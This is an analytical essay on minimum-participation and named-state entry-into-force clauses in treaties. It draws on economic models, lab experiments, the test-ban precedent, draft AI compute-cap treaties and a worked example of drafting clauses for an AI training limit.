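Naming states helps when countries are identical and all gain from a full treaty. In the example with costs of 3, each of the three states gets 3 if the rule requires all of them to join. If the rule requires any two, those two get 1 each and the outsider gets 4, for an average of 2. Countries that do not know who will end up outside should therefore all vote to require everyone.

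In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model countries that choose a minimum participation level before deciding whether to join. They show that countries can agree on a minimum that only some of them will join to meet. Countries that plan to stay out can have reason to accept this rule, because it holds together a group whose work benefits them.

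Differences between countries complicate the choice. In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) found that requiring every country to join would be efficient in their model, but unequal countries may choose a different minimum. Harstad's *Flexible Integration*, prompted by the European Union's constitutional debates, compares rigid cooperation with arrangements that let members opt out. Opting out works better when members differ greatly and each one's policy has little effect on the others. The test ban's eight main targets differed greatly but also cared intensely about one another's weapons, so Harstad's first condition favors opt-outs and the second favors rigid cooperation.

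*Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz 2006) has the model closest to the test ban's problem. In it, countries set a quota of ratifications before learning how much each of them would lose by giving up pollution. If even the countries with the most to lose would gain from universal restraint, the best quota is generally 100 percent. If some countries would lose more than the whole world gains from their restraint, they will never ratify, and the best quota is the lowest one at which the willing countries still have a reason to join.

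That quota can still be very high. In one of Kohnz's examples there are seven countries, each with an even chance of being willing. Every country that pollutes does damage of 1 to each of the seven, and a willing country gains 4 from its own pollution. Under a quota of five, a willing country has to weigh two possibilities:

- Exactly four others ratify, which happens 15 times in 64. Its own ratification then starts the treaty, which removes damage of 5 at a cost of 4, for a gain of 1.
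- Five or six others ratify, which happens 7 times in 64. The treaty would have started anyway, so ratifying costs it 4 and removes damage of only 1, for a loss of 3.

Here a willing country loses on average by ratifying, so none ratifies. Under a quota of six, a willing country's ratification is less likely to be superfluous and more valuable if it is decisive, so it ratifies. But at least six of the seven countries will be willing only 8 times in 128, or about 6 percent of the time, so the best quota in this example fails about 94 percent of the time. Letting willing countries ratify at random under a quota of five improves the average result only slightly.

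A clause that named exactly the willing countries would do much better, because each would know that the treaty depended on it. But to write one, drafters would need to know which countries were willing, and in this model the countries themselves do not know that yet.

Kohnz also considers countries that ratify one after another and can see what the earlier ones did, as real governments can. When some countries will never join, the expected total gain is lower than if all decide at once, because some willing countries hold back in the hope that later ones will ratify and reach the required number.

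### Laboratory tests

Experimenters have tested these ideas by giving small groups money to keep or contribute. A rule that requires everyone in the group has the same effect as a clause that names each of them.

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports an experiment in which 72 people played in fixed groups of six for 20 rounds. In the basic version, each person had 10 points per round, and every contribution of 10 points gave each member of the group 4.5 points. Each person ended the round with 10 points if nobody contributed and 27 if all six did.

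Each round began with a vote on how many members an agreement would need, and the number with the most votes became the rule. People then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had joined, refused or not yet chosen. If enough people joined, the members had to contribute; otherwise nobody did.

In half the groups, all six contributions produced benefits, so the most efficient rule was to require six members. In the other half, contributions after the third produced no benefits, so the most efficient rule was to require three.

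| | Groups that needed six contributors | Groups that needed three contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in which the group chose the most efficient rule | 86 | 59 |
| Rounds in which an agreement then formed under that rule | 82 | 28 |
| Rounds in which any agreement formed | 102 | 57 |
| Average earnings, as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When groups required all six members, the agreement formed 95 percent of the time. McEvoy and colleagues compare the earnings of 87.5 percent with 22 to 60.5 percent in three similar experiments where groups did not set a minimum, though the designs also differed in other ways.

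Three-member agreements failed more than half the time, and people usually blocked them knowingly. In the basic version, each member of a three-member agreement got 13.5 points, the three outsiders got 23.5 each, and everyone got 10 if the agreement failed. The last person needed could see that they would lose 3.5 points by refusing, and often refused. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for the three-member rule. Groups also sometimes required all six people to contribute when only three contributions were useful. The members gained nothing from the extra contributions, but nobody could earn more than they did.

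McEvoy and colleagues explain this with a standard model of inequality aversion. A person's satisfaction equals their own earnings minus *α* times the average amount by which others are ahead of them, counting zero for anyone who isn't ahead. In an agreement of three, each member is 10 points behind three of the other five people, which averages to 6 points across all five. Joining adds 3.5 points to a person's earnings but subtracts 6*α* from their satisfaction through resentment, so anyone whose *α* is above about 0.58 refuses.

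Gerber and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the University of Hamburg with 196 participants, mostly students, but set the rules themselves. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each person had 20 points per round, and each point contributed gave everyone 0.4 points. People decided whether to join without seeing what the others chose.

| Rule | All four joined | Three joined | Agreement formed | Average contribution, out of 20 |
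|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four required | 57% | – | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three required | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four required, then three if that failed | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

The three rules did not differ significantly in how often agreements formed, but people contributed significantly less under the looser rule of three than under either of the other two. Under the rule with a fallback, knowing that the condition might loosen probably made some people less willing to join at first. When the first attempt failed, the second succeeded only about 30 percent of the time. Even so, average contributions under this rule were not significantly below those under the strict rule. This gives modest support to a clause like Ramaker's of 20 June, which began with a strict condition and later relaxed it.

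The two teams interpret their evidence on fairness differently. Gerber and colleagues take the many agreements of three as a sign that few people were strongly averse to inequality, while McEvoy and colleagues emphasise the people who blocked such agreements. But their results are similar. Under the rule of three, agreements formed in 44 percent of rounds in Hamburg and 47 percent in the American experiment, and in both experiments a person should refuse to join a group of three if *α* is above roughly 0.6. The American experiment provides better evidence of deliberate refusal, because people could see when their choice was decisive. In Hamburg, some agreements may have failed because people guessed wrongly about one another. But only six American groups played the version that needed three contributors, so a few stubborn people could have affected the result.

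Security gives rival governments a stronger reason than envy to care about who stays outside a treaty. Pakistan, for example, could be less secure if it stopped testing while India continued. Berdennikov expressed a similar fear about a treaty that bound Russia but not the United States. A looser entry-into-force clause can therefore lose states that would have joined if their rivals had to join too. For this reason, the experiments support naming rivals, provided that all of them would accept the full treaty.

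Every participant in both experiments gained from full participation, so the results cannot show what happens when a participant would not gain, as with the C whose cost is 7. After a failed agreement, the group also lost only one round and could try again minutes later, whereas the test ban's supporters have been waiting for thirty years.

The groups were also very small. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their basic findings to hold in more complex settings. That is doubtful for long lists. If four people decide independently and all four join in 57 percent of attempts, each joins about 87 percent of the time. In a group of 44 people joining at that rate, all of them would join in about two of every thousand attempts.

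### Evidence from real treaties

Statistical work on real treaties is less developed. In *The Participation Dilemma* (2022), a survey of research on environmental agreements, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa note that economists have mostly studied participation through game theory.

Minimum participation rules are common. Gerber and colleagues cite a 2001 analysis that found hardly any international environmental treaties without one. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), an undergraduate paper, classified 74 treaties by whether they had a narrower kind of condition, one that depends on particular states or groups. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties did. Diallo argues that states use demanding conditions where free riding is a greater danger, which fits the three-state example. A government that gives up a weapon may lose a lot if another government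 keeps its own, whereas a government that protects its citizens' rights loses little if another does not. This helps explain why drafters choose such clauses, but it doesn't show whether the clauses bring in the states they name.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that minimum participation rules make ratification easier by reducing uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. This is plausible for any state that would join if enough others did. Such rules would help less with a state like India, which objected to the treaty itself and knew that most other governments supported it.

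Any such comparison also has to separate the effect of the clause from that of the treaty's other demands. Spilker and Koubi, in *Effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, examined whether precise obligations, strong enforcement and difficult domestic approval procedures deter governments from ratifying. If demanding terms do deter governments, and drafters tend to name states in treaties with such terms, those treaties will be ratified slowly even if naming states does no harm. To isolate the effect of naming, researchers would need treaties with similar obligations that differed mainly in whether they named the states whose ratification they required.

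## What AI treaty drafts and agreements require before they take effect

Two draft treaties on artificial intelligence come close to the pair needed for such a comparison. Both would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations, the calculations a computer makes while the system learns from data. One draft would enter into force once any two states had ratified it, while the other relies throughout on the United States and China. Governments have not negotiated either text, so there are no ratifications to compare.

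Miotti published the first draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) while working at the AI company Conjecture. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote the second, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented the second draft as its example agreement. The limit in both drafts is strict enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as they allow.

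Governments have also signed two much milder agreements. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| Text | What it restricts | When it takes effect | If the United States or China stays out |
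|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Training, owning or using AI systems above 10²⁴ operations | 60 days after any two ratifications | It can start without them |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unmonitored clusters of AI chips, research towards superintelligence | No rule | Its governing council cannot work as designed |
| Council of Europe convention | Uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Three to four months after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states | It can start without them |
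| Paris Call | No common limits | At once, for those that signed | It has started without them |

### Starting with any two states

Article XIII of Miotti's draft opens the treaty to every state and brings it into force 60 days after the second ratification. Each later state becomes bound 30 days after it ratifies. This is close to having no threshold, since a treaty needs at least two states and any two, such as Iceland and Uruguay, could bring this one into force.

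Miotti gives no reason for the number. The draft's summary groups entry into force with the "logistics" of implementation. It names the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models, but both of those required far more ratifications. The draft has the same withdrawal rule as the test ban, requiring extraordinary events and six months' notice.

Under this clause, no government could delay the others. The first members could also begin the annual review conferences and start negotiating the international agency that is supposed to enforce the cap.

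Iceland and Uruguay would lose a lot by ratifying first, though, because each party must ban the possession and use of AI systems above the limit as well as their development. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The two countries would therefore have to give up most of the leading AI services while everyone else kept them, and the world would be hardly any safer, because neither country trains such systems. If the treaty required 30 ratifications, a government could ratify early knowing that it would not be bound until 29 others had joined. Miotti's clause gives the second state to ratify no such protection, so the second ratification might take a long time.

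### A draft with no clause on entry into force

None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles sets out how states ratify the agreement or when it enters into force. The commentary discusses historical precedents for almost every article but does not mention this gap. Scher and colleagues say a real agreement would need much more detail and negotiation between governments, which may be why they left this out. They cite the test-ban treaty as a precedent for their wording on satellites and other national means of monitoring, but do not mention that the treaty is not in force.

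Three provisions nevertheless depend on the date of entry into force:

- Each party has 120 days from that date to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility.
- The agreement's governing council must hold the first review conference three years after it.
- A model trained before it counts as an existing model. Its owner may keep running it, but may add no more than 10²³ operations of further training.

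The last of these gives AI companies a reason to finish their biggest training runs before the agreement takes effect. France and China similarly completed their nuclear tests while diplomats in Geneva were finishing the text of the test-ban treaty. The longer an AI agreement waited for ratifications, the more models would be permitted.

If negotiators adopted the draft as it stands and agreed on nothing else, the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and every negotiating state would have to ratify. If only the United States and China were negotiating, this would have the same effect as a clause naming them both, but each additional government that joined the negotiations would also get a veto.

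The draft's other articles make it depend on the United States and China. Its Executive Council initially has only these two members. They decide by consensus, pay for the regular budget, and can each veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. If the agreement took effect without China, one of the two council seats would belong to a non-member and nobody could lawfully begin a training run of that size.

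The commentary explicitly says why a viable agreement "would require that both countries are party to" it. By the paper's estimate, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without wider enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The agreement therefore needs the United States and China first, and then nearly every other country.

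An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread power more widely, through a council with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. According to its commentary, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have floundered from the start without the five original nuclear powers as central partners. But that treaty took effect without France and China, which stayed out until 1992, so it is a better precedent for requiring a few indispensable states than for requiring all the great powers. The November 2025 version reduced the five to two, on the ground that an agreement can respond faster when fewer governments have to approve a change.

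The two-member council can amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, whereas any party could block an amendment to the test ban. The council could not use this power to fix a badly chosen list of required states, because it would not exist until the agreement was in force. The test ban's amendment process has the same limit. Smaller governments might also hesitate to ratify a text that two others could rewrite.

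The paper also describes a staged version of the agreement, a hypothetical path of six stages with no dates or numbers of ratifications. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and both governments begin tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used. The full agreement starts in the fourth stage, which the paper covers in a single sentence stating that the agreement's measures are implemented.

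The test ban's signatories also began monitoring before entry into force, but they had a commission with compulsory dues. The first two stages of the MIRI plan rely on declarations and voluntary disclosure, so a change of government in either country could end them.

### What it would cost to stay out

Like the test ban, Miotti's draft sets no penalty for a state that stays out. By contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Members may not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-member unless the technical body authorises the sale, and the body's default is to refuse.

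A member may take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council come first. The other members agree not to treat a strike that meets these conditions as aggression.

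A treaty can use trade penalties instead of a named-state clause to discourage free riding. Penalties disadvantage only the states that stay out and let the treaty go ahead, whereas the clause stops it for everybody. The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits were a mild form of such penalties.

The MIRI draft would raise a much more serious legal objection than Article XIV did. The test ban required nothing of India, but under the MIRI draft, a state that had never accepted the limit could be attacked for exceeding it. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Even governments that do not want to build superintelligence might refuse to endorse such a precedent.

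The penalties also depend on the United States and China both joining. A coalition without the United States would have to withhold AI chips from the home country of Nvidia, which designs most of them, and threaten force against a nuclear power. The draft relies on persuasion to bring in those two states. It predicts that leaders will act once they understand the danger, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet.

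Taiwan probably could not deposit a ratification with the United Nations, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. This matters for an AI treaty because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but declares itself bound by its principles, and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. An AI treaty could get Taiwan's cooperation this way, but a named-state clause could not easily make entry into force depend on that cooperation.

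### The agreements that governments have signed

The Council of Europe's convention needs ratification by five signatories, "including at least three Council of Europe member states", according to the Council, as quoted in Enzai's *The World's First Multilateral AI Treaty*. Once they have ratified, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If that happened on 10 January 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

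The record *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China, India or Russia. In October 2026 it showed one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. That ratification counts towards the five required, but the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs four more, at least three of them from member states. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

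The AI convention has a low threshold for taking effect, but ratification has been slow. It had one ratification after 25 months, while the test ban collected 30 in its first 30 months, even though the test ban's supporters had good reason to doubt that it would take effect soon. The comparison is slightly unfair because the AI convention's one ratification, by the EU, covers 27 countries. Still, the delay is due to signatories being slow to ratify rather than to a holdout.

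They may see little to gain from hurrying. According to the Council of Europe, the convention does not apply to national defence, or to research and development except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can apply its principles directly to private companies, as Norway has chosen to do, or take other measures, as Ukraine has. A convention like this can start without the leading AI powers because it does not require anyone to give up an advantage that a rival might keep. A cap on training would require that, so the convention's entry-into-force clause is a poor model for one.

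The Paris Call needed only signatures, not ratification, because it is a declaration. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories promised to have AI systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

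Some leading American companies signed the agreement, although it started without the United States and China. A treaty among the same six countries could not have included these companies, because companies cannot ratify treaties. But they can drop their promises at will, and they must compete with Google and Meta, which made none. The absence of the United States and China does not fully explain the weak terms, since declarations are often vague even when everyone signs. Neither country joined despite those terms, so making an agreement undemanding is not always enough to bring them in.

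### Who is outside at the start, and how the agreement ends

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and all the members of NATO have signed a cap on training like MIRI's, and that a few countries with weaker but significant AI industries have not. He asks how the agreement should end. The assumption suits that question, but it would be demanding as a condition for entry into force. NATO has 32 members, so a clause requiring all of them and China to ratify would name 33 states. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 33 would ratify would be about 18 percent.

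Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, such as progress in making AI systems safe and in preparing society for them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A party could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

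How much notice a member must give before withdrawing depends on which states stayed out of the treaty. Finke imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre to house them. Companies have built a large data centre in as little as four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound by the cap when the outsider caught up. If no outsider could do this, he would leave out the right to withdraw. Scher and colleagues, who plan to deny outsiders the chips, require twelve months' notice. They also require a departing state to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

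An agreement that takes effect without a capable state may therefore have to make it easier for its members to leave. Naming that state as one that must join before the agreement takes effect would reduce this need, but only until the state withdrew.

Finke also describes how a veto like India's could arise over ending a treaty. One possible condition for lifting the cap is the creation of a joint international AI project. He points out that if the agreement could end only once a particular state had joined the project, that state would have considerable influence over keeping everyone else under the cap. He suggests that the parties could instead choose a smaller group whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase.

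## Drafting the clause for an AI treaty: a worked example

Suppose a group of governments, including the United States and China, has negotiated a treaty that forbids any AI training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Miotti's and MIRI's drafts, and about twice the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend they would have passed the limit around the end of 2025, so the treaty would restrain the leading American companies as soon as it took effect. Companies could keep using the models they already have. The negotiators have settled everything except how the treaty enters into force.

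### Sorting the obligations

A treaty's obligations do not all have to take effect at the same time. For each one, drafters can ask whether a state that accepted it would still want to comply with it if its main rival did not join the treaty.

| Obligation | Worth keeping without the rival? |
|---|---|
| No training above the limit | No, for a state whose companies could exceed it |
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | No |
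| No sales of AI chips to outsiders | Only if the main suppliers take part |
| A national register of large groups of AI chips | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report violations | Yes |
| Warnings to other members about serious incidents | Mostly |
| An international monitoring body | Yes, if enough members pay for it |

The training limit most clearly depends on a rival's participation. If the United States stopped at 10²⁷ operations and China did not, American companies would give up their lead and the dangerous systems would still be built, somewhat later. Inspections also depend on a rival taking part. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and no government is likely to accept that for its best laboratories unless its rival does too.

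A register of chips is useful to a government whatever other governments do, because it shows who on its territory could carry out a very large run. Any two members can benefit from exchanging incident warnings. A report of what went wrong may reveal how a system works, but members can limit the reports to what others need to protect themselves.

The answer also varies by country. Norway has no company close to the limit, so it could accept the limit while giving up almost nothing. Most of the test ban's 44 listed states also had little to give up.

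The first three obligations in the table therefore belong in one part of the treaty, with a demanding condition for entry into force, and the other four in a part that can start with a few members.

### The states that matter in 2026

A state's ratification is necessary if the limit would not be worth keeping without it, either because the state can exceed the limit itself or because it can supply the chips that let others do so. Most figures in the next table come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *What you need to know about AI chips*. The estimate of China's lag is one Finke uses.

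| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Received 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022; home of Nvidia and most leading developers |
| China | Received or made about 10 percent; its best models are about seven months behind |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly there |
| South Korea | Home of two of the three main makers of the fast memory these chips need |
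| Netherlands | Home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines |

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. A run of 10²⁷ operations lasting 100 days would therefore need about 290,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal power. Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to exceed the limit.

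It would not have been easy, because those chips are scattered. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres. One built in Inner Mongolia by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American site. A Chinese developer might have to link several sites or rent chips abroad, but a treaty meant to last for years cannot assume that the developer would fail.

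No third country has both the developers and the chips. A rich government could try to acquire both, but it would have to buy the chips from the suppliers in the table. The case for naming Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands is that they could refuse to sell. China depends on them too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

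However, the treaty needs these suppliers' export controls more than their ratifications. The United States and several allies already restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China without any treaty. If the Dutch parliament failed to ratify, the Dutch government could still refuse export licences to a state trying to exceed the limit.

That leaves two necessary states, and the United States may be the harder one to bring in. The test ban froze the lead of the governments that had already tested most, which was India's complaint. A limit on the size of training runs would instead stop the leader first and let followers catch up to the limit. The United States would keep its larger stock of chips for running AI systems, but China would still have good reason to favor the limit. American ratification would also depend on the Senate.

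### Taiwan, companies and lists that age

If the clause listed Taiwan as a state, China would refuse to join. Drafters could try to avoid this by naming factories instead, so that the limit would start once inspectors had access to the plants that make, say, 90 percent of advanced AI chips. But Beijing would see that this gives Taiwan a veto in practice, even without calling it a state. It is safer to leave Taiwan out of the clause and rely on a separate inspection arrangement like the one Scher and colleagues suggest.

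Such an arrangement would be valuable for monitoring. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US alone takes over 70 percent of global AI computing power, widening its gap with China"), Epoch AI traces chips around the world partly by using customs records and the fact that nearly all advanced chips are packaged in Taiwan. Inspectors could count those chips there.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Companies cannot ratify a treaty, but all five are American, so ratification by the United States would cover them if the treaty also applied to them abroad. If the limit applied only to a member's territory, an American company could train in a country outside the treaty. Limiting only a member's own companies would miss foreign customers who rent its data centres, and Epoch AI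 notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips located outside China. The duty should therefore cover training runs on a member's territory and runs by its companies anywhere, even though two governments will then sometimes be responsible for the same run.

Lists also go out of date, as Annex 2 of the test ban has. The clause could instead define the required states by what they can do. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach on the IAEA's board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board's membership can therefore change without an amendment.

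This works well for a board that already exists, but less well for a condition that states are still trying to meet. If the treaty required every country capable of a 10²⁷ run to ratify, each new large data centre could add a required state and further delay entry into force. Since only two states are necessary, a short list with an expiry date is simpler than a definition.

### Four clauses

The first clause follows the test ban.

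> This Treaty enters into force 90 days after every State listed in Annex A has deposited its ratification.

Annex A lists ten states: the United States, China, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, India and the United Arab Emirates. It covers the leading developers, the main suppliers that can be named, and several countries with the money or engineers to build a large data centre. If each state had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all ten would ratify would be about 60 percent.

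The second clause names only the two states the limit cannot work without. It also requires a number of other states to join, to give the treaty some breadth and share its costs.

> This Treaty enters into force 90 days after the United States of America, the People's Republic of China and any ten other States have deposited their ratifications.

The third clause borrows from the climate agreements.

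> This Treaty enters into force 90 days after at least 20 States have deposited their ratifications, provided that those States then hold at least 85 percent of the world's AI computing power.

The fourth clause separates the two groups of obligations. Part I of the treaty contains the register, the protection for employees, the incident warnings and the monitoring body. Part II contains the training limit, inspections and the ban on selling chips to outsiders.

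> 1. Part I enters into force 30 days after any five States have ratified.
>
> 2. Part II enters into force 30 days after the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have both ratified.
>
> 3. Before then, any signatory may declare that it will apply Part II provisionally. It may make its declaration conditional on another State making the same declaration, and may end provisional application on 30 days' notice.
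>
> 4. If Part II is not in force twelve months after this Treaty opens for signature, the ratifying States shall meet then and every six months afterwards. Any of them may then accept Part II as binding among those that do the same.

Paragraph 3 lets the United States announce that it will observe the limit from the day China does. Paragraph 4, modeled on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, lets each state waive the entry-into-force conditions for itself, so no vote can bind a government before its rival is bound.

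### The trouble with counting computing power

The third clause looks neutral because it names no states, but it could let the treaty take effect without China. If China holds 10 percent of the world's computing power, the other states hold 90 percent and could pass the 85 percent mark without it. The United States could then be bound while China was not, which is the result that naming states is supposed to prevent.

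Whether China has a veto depends on what the drafters count. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Counted by chips, the other states have 82 percent and cannot start the treaty without China. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave China 15 percent of the computing power in large clusters, which would put the other states exactly at the 85 percent threshold.

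Smuggling makes the measurement less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If the rest of China's stock is about 1.3 million, China's share of the world's stock could be from about 9 to 17 percent. Beijing would have to declare smuggled chips to claim its veto, and Washington would have to accept the declaration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes a count by owner instead of location, which leaves out smuggled chips.

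Raising the threshold to 91 percent would give China a veto at its 10 percent share, but it would also give one to any group of other states that together held more than 9 percent.

Total computing power is also a poor measure of the danger. As of May 2026, Epoch AI thought that most AI computing probably did not go to the leading developers. A share of the computing used for the most advanced training runs would fit the treaty's purpose better. In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all of it. A 90 percent threshold on that measure might require both countries to join, but companies often keep the size of their runs secret, so applying it would depend on disputed figures. Since everyone already knows which two states the threshold would pick out, the clause might as well name them.

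### Running the clauses through four events

The next table covers four invented events: the Senate rejects the treaty, South Korea demands something in return for ratifying, China withdraws its ratification before the treaty takes effect, and Saudi Arabia builds a data centre large enough to exceed the limit.

| Event | Long list | Two names and ten others | 85 percent of computing power | Staged start |
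|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US Senate rejects the treaty | Nothing starts | Nothing starts | Nothing starts | Part I starts; Part II waits |
| South Korea demands a price | It can block everything | Another state can take its place | Others can probably make up its share | No effect on entry into force |
| China withdraws its ratification | Nothing starts | Nothing starts | The treaty may start without China | Part I continues; Part II waits |
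| Saudi Arabia becomes able to exceed the limit | The treaty can start without it | The treaty can start without it | Its new chips lower everyone else's share | The treaty can start without it; members can respond at a review |

If the Senate rejected the treaty, the training limit would not enter into force under any of the four clauses. Under the staged clause, the president could still declare provisional application, much as the United States took part provisionally in the 1994 agreement on seabed mining without the Senate's approval. But doing so after a vote against the treaty would be provocative, and the next president could end it with a month's notice. The staged clause would preserve the monitoring body and the register, so both would be running if a later Senate changed its mind. If the Dutch parliament rejected the treaty instead, only the long list would block it.

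South Korea's demand shows the problem with padding a list. In the bargaining example, a required state could hold out for a payment of up to what the others stood to gain. Under the long list, each of the eight middle powers could do this, and the last to ratify has the most bargaining power, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. Under the other clauses, South Korea still has some bargaining power, because members want its help in keeping memory chips from outsiders. But a payment would then buy export restrictions instead of a signature. Members could also offer benefits to everyone who joins. Wasil and colleagues point out that the bodies overseeing nuclear and chemical treaties help members use those technologies peacefully, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications.

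Drafters cannot do much about a government that changes its mind before entry into force. The treaty could count a ratification even if the state later withdraws it, but then the limit might take effect without China, and the United States would not accept that. It would be safer to leave little time between the two ratifications. The American and Chinese governments could deposit them on the same day, as France and the United Kingdom did for the test ban.

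If China or the United States withdraws after the treaty enters into force, Part II should let the other suspend the limit from the day the withdrawal takes effect. Finke's four months' notice would give members time to react while an outsider built a data centre, but China and the United States already have data centres, so either could begin a forbidden run the day it left. Either country might also stop cooperating without leaving. Russia suspended its part in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

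None of the clauses handles Saudi Arabia's data centre well. One American site, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts, could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in roughly six weeks. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe. Some will never be built, but the fastest one-gigawatt project in Finke's paper is scheduled to take only a year.

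Under the share clause, the newcomer could delay the treaty without intending to. If the ratifying states held 86 of the world's 100 units of computing power and Saudi Arabia added two more units, their share would fall to 84.3 percent, just below the threshold. Drafters could prevent this by fixing the figures on the day of signature, as the Kyoto Protocol did by using emissions figures from 1990, but the clause would then rely on old data.

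Finke suggests that if a capable outsider appears, members might be able to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. But the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee. If the treaty discusses newcomers, the parties have foreseen them, so it should include its own rule on when members may suspend the limit.

A new company in a country that has already joined causes none of these problems, because that country's ratification covers it.

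The long list does worst in these tests because it adds eight vetoes without making the limit more effective. The share clause can bind one rival without the other. The clause with two names and the staged clause treat the training limit almost identically, but only the staged clause keeps any of the treaty working after a refusal.

### Ratification and the pace of AI

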